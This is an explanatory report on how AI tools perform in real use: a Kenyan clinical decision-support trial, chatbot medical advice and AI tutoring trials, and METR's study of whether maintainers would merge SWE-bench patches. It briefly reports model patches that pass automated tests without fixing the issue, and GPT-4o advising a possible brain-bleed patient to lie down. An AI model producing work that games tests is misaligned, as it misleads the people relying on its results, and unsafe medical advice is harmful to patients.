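Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which for an event this rare means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant.

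The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and for treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). A 71% increase in the odds of a good plan is a smaller percentage increase in the number of good plans. For example, if 60% of plans were good without the tool, the odds would rise from 1.5 to 2.57 with it, which means 72% of plans would be good.

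### Why the crude and adjusted results differ

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool, while the adjusted figure is favourable. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread differently across clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures without tool | Failures with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
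| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic but appears to increase them overall (Simpson's paradox), because most patients whose clinicians use it attend the clinic where failures are more common.

The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics like Zimmerman had higher failure rates for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted analysis compares patients within clinics as far as possible. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so that one busy clinician with unusual results doesn't dominate the result.

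The adjusted figure is the better guide because the clinics were so unbalanced, but it is an estimate from a statistical model with about a hundred failures in each group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported that estimate as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the group with the tool had eight more failures. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. Failures were so rare that a dozen undetected ones among these patients could noticeably shift the result.

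Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so clinics with few failures will mostly show the same direction as the average.

### Where benefit could be lost

The tool helps a patient only if it detects a problem and gives sound advice, the clinician changes the treatment in response, and that change makes a difference to the illness.

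The model missed many problems. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green, compared with 54% where it was yellow and 68% where it was red. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the colours had no clear relation to the error rate.

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of the assistant's advice that came with red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, either definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%). It judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

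Clinicians followed this advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so much of the potential benefit was probably lost at this step. Advice may also have been missed in the case of an infant who died in the first study. The tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the infant's breathing, but alerts did not always appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

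Management can change how clinicians respond to the alerts. At the start of the first study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed coaches in each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share fell to 20% among those with the tool. The trial added no incentives, so the tool may have a larger effect with such encouragement than the trial found.

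The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from one another. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool for weeks. In the first study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If clinicians in the comparison group kept such habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

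Better notes did not clearly lead to better treatment. The trial found no improvement in any of the several specific decisions it examined. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The panel judged antibiotic use correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults concerned, compared with 5.5% without it. Most of these comparisons involve few patients and could have missed a real improvement, but they provide little evidence that the higher ratings for treatment plans came from different prescriptions.

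Even a better treatment may not change the outcome, because many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The two studies' results support this. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the first study's visits, but only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. The studies used different raters and definitions, but the gap is so wide that most of these errors evidently had no consequence the trial could record.

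The outcome measure also has problems. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who leaves with an unnecessary antibiotic may feel well looked after. If a tool leads clinicians to withhold it, more patients could return to a clinic, and some of those visits might count as treatment failures.

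### What the trial could detect

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. With 4,650 patients in each group and a failure rate of about 2%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98/4,650), or 0.29 percentage points. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.8 percentage points.

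This assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the variance by 1.5, which raises the detectable difference to about 1 point. The trial was therefore likely to detect an effect only if the tool prevented half of all treatment failures, which is the effect size the planners had designed the trial to detect.

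The first study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% reduction in errors would lower the failure rate from 2% to 1.74%. The true effect could be larger if red alerts catch the most dangerous mistakes, or smaller because some patients get worse despite correct treatment. With a drop of 0.26 percentage points, the trial would have had only about an 11% chance of a statistically significant result.

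The number of patients needed in each group, before allowing for clustering, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 above, before rounding.

| Difference to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors fall from 56.6% to 49.4% | 750 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
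| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.74% | 43,000 |

Multiplying the last figure by 1.5 for clustering gives about 64,000 per group, or 128,000 patients in all. Agweyu and colleagues cite a separate calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR the number was about 139,000. The researchers decided against extending the trial.

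### No effect shown is not the same as no effect

The conclusion in the trial's abstract, that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", is stronger than the evidence supports. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a fall of nearly half in the odds of failure and with a small increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If this applied to all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, it would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more.

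To show that the tool makes no important difference, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. A fall of 13 per 1,000 would be important, since only about 20 patients per 1,000 have a failure to begin with.

But the trial doesn't show a benefit either, and 23% is probably a poor estimate of the true size of any effect. The 23% figure is larger than the reduction in treatment errors in the first study. In a trial with so little power, chance can easily make the estimate much too high or too low.

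The evidence on safety is also limited. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, and the independent reviewers attributed no serious event to it. But only 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it went to hospital or died. The odds ratio was again 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data do not exclude the possibility that the tool nearly doubled the odds of these outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out rare harms.

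### Judging the tool by the decisions

Process measures record what clinicians do, such as whether they test for malaria before prescribing a malaria drug, while outcome measures record what happens to patients. When bad outcomes are rare, there is a practical case for relying on process measures. By the calculation above, 750 visits per group would be enough to detect the first study's reduction in treatment errors, but detecting the resulting change in treatment failures might take 43,000 per group.

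Process measures can also capture benefits that appear after a trial ends. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed. If Njeri had missed it, the boy's cold would probably have cleared within 14 days and the trial would have recorded no failure.

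This argument holds only if the process is known to improve the outcome. For some medical decisions, the evidence for this is already strong. If trials have shown that a drug saves lives, a tool that gets more of the right patients onto that drug doesn't need another trial that measures deaths. There is no such evidence that treatment plans with higher overall ratings lead to better outcomes, and expert ratings of lessons were only weakly related to what pupils learned. Clinicians can also raise a rating just by writing fuller notes, particularly when the tool checks for the same things as the raters.

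The most convincing process measures for AI Consult would therefore be specific actions that earlier research has shown to benefit patients, checked against pharmacy and laboratory records where possible. The trial's prescribing and diagnosis figures are the closest to such measures, and they showed no clear improvement. Detecting a moderate change in them would take more patients with each condition than the trial had, but far fewer than 100,000.

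How much evidence a clinic needs before adopting the tool also depends on what the tool costs. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and an analysis added after the trial found that patients in the tool group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. That saving doesn't account for the cost of building and maintaining the system, or of the coaching that got clinicians to act on the alerts. A clinic could reasonably adopt such a cheap tool for its effect on decisions while continuing to monitor for serious harm, which the trial was too small to rule out.

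## Trials of people using a model for medical advice and for school practice

In the Kenyan trial, a trained clinician mediated between the model and the patient. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms must decide for themselves what to tell it and how much of its answer to believe. For pupils who practise with a chatbot, the important outcome is what they can do later without it. In randomised experiments on both uses, the model's performance was a poor predictor of the person's performance.

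### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, then decide what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate, and participants got credit if they named at least one from the list.

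The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chat window, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

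Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. For people using the models, the figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using models on the level of care, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of just under half.

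The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people conversed with the model. An answer got credit if any condition it named was correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone may well have named more. For the level of care, which has a single right answer, the gap was only about 12 percentage points.

Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but in 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario, so participants had probably left out something the models needed. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had.

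The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists, so participants' mistakes were probably not entirely due to ignoring good advice. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 38.7% were on the lists, which is barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition at least as often as the other models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

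The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to mention.

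The models also made mistakes. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which doctors would want to know. But a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign even without that detail, so the advice to lie down was wrong.

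People may leave out more details when working from a written scenario than when describing their own symptoms, since someone in real pain knows where it hurts. Paid volunteers also have less reason than a worried patient to keep asking questions. On the other hand, real patients may be frightened, and they have no clear written description of their symptoms to copy from.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

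Developers commonly test medical models with exam questions, and sometimes with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues tried both methods to see whether either would have predicted the results with real people.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario. Benchmark scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. This second finding is less certain because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one more correct answer would raise the score by about 17 percentage points.

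A simulated patient is a second model that plays the part of the person seeking advice. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions as the participants. They ran 300 such conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. Simulating patients is far cheaper than recruiting people.

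The simulated patients did much better than real people. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, perhaps because ten copies of one model given the same text tend to describe the symptoms in much the same way.

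To measure how well the simulations predicted real results, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating simulated accuracy to real accuracy across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people also did 10 points better. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. Some flattening of the line is inevitable when nearly all the simulated results are 0% or 100%. But for relevant conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulations did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

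These results come from one short prompt and a 2024 model. A developer could tell simulated patients to forget symptoms or ask leading questions, or could train them on real conversations. The developer would still need a trial with people to show that the simulated patients had come to behave like real ones.

### Practice with GPT-4 and exams without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

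The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a plain chat window in which GPT-4 had instructions to help with the problem. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers.

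The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average mark for the textbook group and the estimated effect of each tool. Adding them together gives these marks:

| Practice with | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%, compared with the textbook group. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and left exam marks about the same. A school judging the tools only by practice marks would have concluded that both worked very well.

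A practice mark reflects both the pupil's ability and the tool's help, while the exam measures only the pupil's ability. Suppose a pupil who can solve three problems out of ten copies every answer from a tool that is right half the time. The pupil's practice mark rises from three to five, but by copying, the pupil gets none of the practice that comes from struggling through the problems with a textbook.

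GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, so its errors could also have misled the pupils. But two findings suggest that pupils copied its answers. Those who had used it did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the problems on which it often made errors of logic. Simple arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, also lowered practice marks about as much as errors of logic did. The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

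Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils, so the trial can't show which change prevented the harm. The evidence on errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure how much pupils remembered weeks later.

The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, though they had not.

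Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. Greater accuracy would make a guarded tutor more dependable, but with an unguarded tutor it would probably widen the gap between practice and exam marks, because a pupil who copied every answer would get close to full marks on the practice problems.

### Tutoring trials of 2025 and 2026

Several later trials found that pupils did learn more. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The trial had 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, and the tool raised test results by 0.258 standard deviations. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Google developed the tool and helped run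 the trial, although the researchers registered their plan in advance.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) review other positive results in *One Click Away*. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor built for the course as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. In five UK secondary schools, a Google model wrote tutoring messages, which a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils who received them did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* also describe this human check.

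In most of these trials, something other than the model started or supervised the conversation. Oreopoulos and Low tested what happens when pupils must ask for help themselves. For two years, randomly chosen year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools spent their remedial mathematics sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints but not answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

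The programme raised mathematics results by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. This is a real gain for about $15 per pupil per year, but it is close to what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without AI. Usage records also suggest that the tutor contributed little. Although 96% of pupils tried it, the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

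Use was even lower in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), which reports two trials of an AI reading tutor for younger children. Nearly half of the children working independently never used it, even though they had a scheduled time for it, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage the children raised weekly use by one to four minutes.

To find out what the AI adds, researchers need to compare the same software with and without it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Half had an AI tutor that stepped in after mistakes, and the other half saw a worked solution. A random half of the pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. All were due to take a short test about a week later.

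Among pupils who had to get three correct answers in a row before moving on, the AI tutor raised the chance of a correct answer straight after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. A week later, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered a question of the type they had practised first, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This 3.2-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but it is nearly as large as the gain from practising this type of question at all, which was about four points. Among pupils who could move on freely, the tutor had almost no effect on later results.

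The three-in-a-row rule was a poor proxy for learning. Without the AI tutor, it raised the share of pupils who achieved a streak on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points but did not improve their results a week later. Practice software often treats such a streak as mastery of a topic, so a company could report a large improvement even if pupils remembered no more of the material.

### What students ask course tutors for

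Test results alone do not show how students use a tutor. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in four university courses. Most came from optional tutors that asked guiding questions or set practice problems, but a hundred conversations were from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their work.

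GPT-5 classified each message by whether the student was seeking an answer or exploring an idea. With the optional tutors, 66.5% of conversations were mainly answer-seeking and 15.5% exploratory, compared with 92% and 2% with the unrestricted assistant. Use of the optional tutors also peaked before exams, with one tutor getting 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week.

Some students avoided hints as well. Kobler and colleagues score this avoidance from 0 to 1, where demanding the answer counts as 1 and ignoring the hint counts as 0.5. In a biochemistry course, the score was 0.16 with a flexible tutor that gave the answer if a student insisted, and 0.33 with a stricter tutor that withheld it until the student showed understanding. The strictness may have made students more resistant, but the stricter tutor was also used later in the semester, when students were under more pressure.

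The paper's abstract says that students ask for solutions to "verbatim assignment questions" when a tool is part of the course. The human ratings provide little support for this. Raters found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the 245 conversations they read. The automatic measure greatly overestimated dependence for one tutor built around past exam papers, flagging 72% of its conversations, while human raters flagged 7%.

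Kobler and colleagues did not measure learning, and asking for an answer is not always a bad way to learn. A student who has worked through a past exam paper, for example, needs to know whether their answers are right. Kobler and colleagues also conclude that the way a course introduces a tool affects its use more than the tool's design or students' preferences do. But the data on the unrestricted assistant came from a single course that differed from the others in subject, students and software, so they can't be used to separate the effects of introduction, design and preference.

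Their evidence on satisfaction is useful because developers often evaluate tutors by asking whether students liked them. Students rated ChatGPT's replies in 100 conversations from another dataset, and the ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how exploratory the students' messages were. Similarly, in the medical trial, GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they had done worse at naming conditions.

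### What newer models and better interfaces might change

A model that simply gives the right answer would help a patient, who needs a good decision today, but could harm a pupil, who needs to learn how to find the answer. Better models will therefore affect the two uses differently.

In the medical trial, models given the whole scenario already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so better models could improve little on that. They chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, which left much more room for improvement. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji describes a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which a newer product, OpenAI's medical question service ChatGPT Health, also did badly on level of care. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeking care within a day or two instead of immediately. The test used written cases, so no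 patient had left anything out. The advice was more accurate when the cases included vital signs or laboratory results, which suggests that a link to a patient's records or a home monitor might help.

A chatbot could draw out details that patients omit by taking a history as a doctor does, asking where the pain is and how it began before suggesting a cause. It could also end with one clear recommendation instead of a list. Both ideas are consistent with the transcripts, but Bean and colleagues did not test them. They caution that newer models might score higher on benchmarks without helping users more. Their scenarios and conversations are public, so other researchers could repeat the trial with current models fairly easily.

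The evidence so far suggests that changing how pupils use an AI tutor helps learning more than changing the model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using the more capable ChatGPT-4. This is weak evidence about today's models, because both models are old and the studies differed in many other ways. A Taiwanese trial by Chung and colleagues, covered by The Hechinger Report, made a more direct comparison. All the students learned Python with the same AI tutor, but those given problems in a personalised order did better than those who worked from easy to hard. The students had volunteered, so they were probably more motivated than most.

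Khan Academy has also redesigned its tutor, Khanmigo, to start automatically during practice. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students. Khan Academy rolled out the redesign to school districts only after the Tennessee trial had ended, so the trial could not measure its effect.

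## Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would accept

Coding benchmarks should predict usefulness better than benchmarks of teaching or medicine, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. AI companies have widely reported their models' scores on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which marks code automatically with tests. But maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept, so they also care whether others can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it causes problems the tests don't cover.

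### How SWE-bench Verified marks a patch

The benchmark's problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone then submits a change to the code, called a patch or pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official version. Each problem pairs an issue with the human-written patch that resolved it.

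OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark scores a model. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Two sets of tests then run on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

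Some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, were unfair or unreliable. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means a model's patches passed all the tests on 300 problems.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

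The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. It asked them to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet. Of the 296 AI patches, 265 appear to have passed the automated tests and 31 to have failed. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed.

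METR reports that acceptance by maintainers was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score, or 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its patch passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the tests to having only poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality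 was clearly worse than the Claude models'.

The first two reasons are more damaging to the benchmark than the third, because tests are supposed to check whether a patch fixes the bug, not whether its code is clumsy.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict. METR calculated its standard errors by resampling patches, so they don't reflect how much the result might change with other maintainers or the nine projects it left out.

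METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's was 39 minutes by the tests and 2 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

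Each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models tested are now more than a year old.

### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the score that flawless work would get and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. The classroom study uses a similar division to correct for noise in value-added scores.

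The division is exact only under two conditions. Reviewers must accept a good AI patch as often as a good human one, and they must never accept a bad patch. Without those conditions, the relation is

acceptance rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of patches that are good, s is the chance that a reviewer accepts a good patch, and f is the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. The table shows what a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean under different assumptions.

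| Good AI patches accepted (s) | Bad AI patches accepted (f) | Share that are good (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 50% |
| 55% | 0% | 62% |
| 85% | 0% | 40% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |

The adjusted figure may be too low or too high. METR acknowledges that reviewers might have recognised AI code by its style, and human patches because their own project had merged them. Either could have made them harder on good AI patches than on good human ones, which would make the figure too low. But the reviewers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, so they may have let some bad patches through, which would make it too high.

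The 68% may also partly reflect rising standards rather than noise. If a project has raised its standards since it merged a patch, a maintainer could be right to reject that patch today. In that case, the raw rate is the better estimate of what the project would merge now, and the adjusted rate compares the models with earlier human contributors.

METR did not directly test the assumption that reviewers treat good AI patches and good human patches alike. It split the patches between the two scikit-learn maintainers rather than having both review the same ones, which would have shown whether they disagreed more often about the AI patches. Still, the assumption would have to be badly wrong for the gap to disappear. If 58% of the AI patches were good and maintainers accepted only 23%, they would have accepted about 39% of good AI patches, compared with 68% of good human ones. That seems unlikely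 in a blind review, particularly since some of the rejected patches didn't work.

METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty from the small number of human patches. With 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points.

Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. By this lower standard, the raw gap between the automated score and the maintainers' judgment was 23.8 points. This measure depends less on the correction, which divides by 85% instead of 68% and leaves a gap of about 18 points.

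### Is acceptance improving more slowly?

METR also fitted straight lines to the five models' results by release date. The rate at which maintainers accepted the code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. If that is right, the benchmark overstates how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are now. But the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, and METR calls the evidence weak.

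The difference falls to 4.1 points a year if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out. This excludes only GPT-5, which lowered the end of the acceptance trend line because it was released late in the period and combined a high automated score with poor code quality. With four models left, the standard error is 12.1, so acceptance could be improving much faster or much more slowly than test scores. The difference also varied by project. It was more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but for scikit-learn acceptance improved faster than the automated score.

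People still argued publicly about the trend. One critic fitted several curves to the acceptance rates, leaving out one model at a time, and found that a flat line predicted the omitted model's rate slightly better than a rising one. The critic concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five results are too few to support that conclusion, because a flat line will often predict the fifth result better than a rising line estimated from four noisy ones, even if there is real improvement. Others objected that METR had mixed companies' best models with mid-range ones, and that the big jump in quality came with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, after the study's last model. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* makes a similar point about newer models.

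In the same article, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, says that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, a time horizon of 8 minutes would grow to 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months. This estimate assumes that the horizon measured by maintainers' decisions doubles as fast as the one measured by tests, which the study could not establish.

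### How long the work takes

A patch that needs another hour of work may still save its author time overall. METR had earlier run a randomised trial to measure how AI affects developers' working time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

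The outcome was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

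Becker and colleagues explain why the large gains found in earlier studies are hard to interpret. Some studies used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done if the code is wordier or developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In the METR trial, developers defined each task before the coin flip, and the recorded time included making any changes that reviewers asked for. That time is therefore a better measure of the benefit to the developer than a test score or a merge decision.

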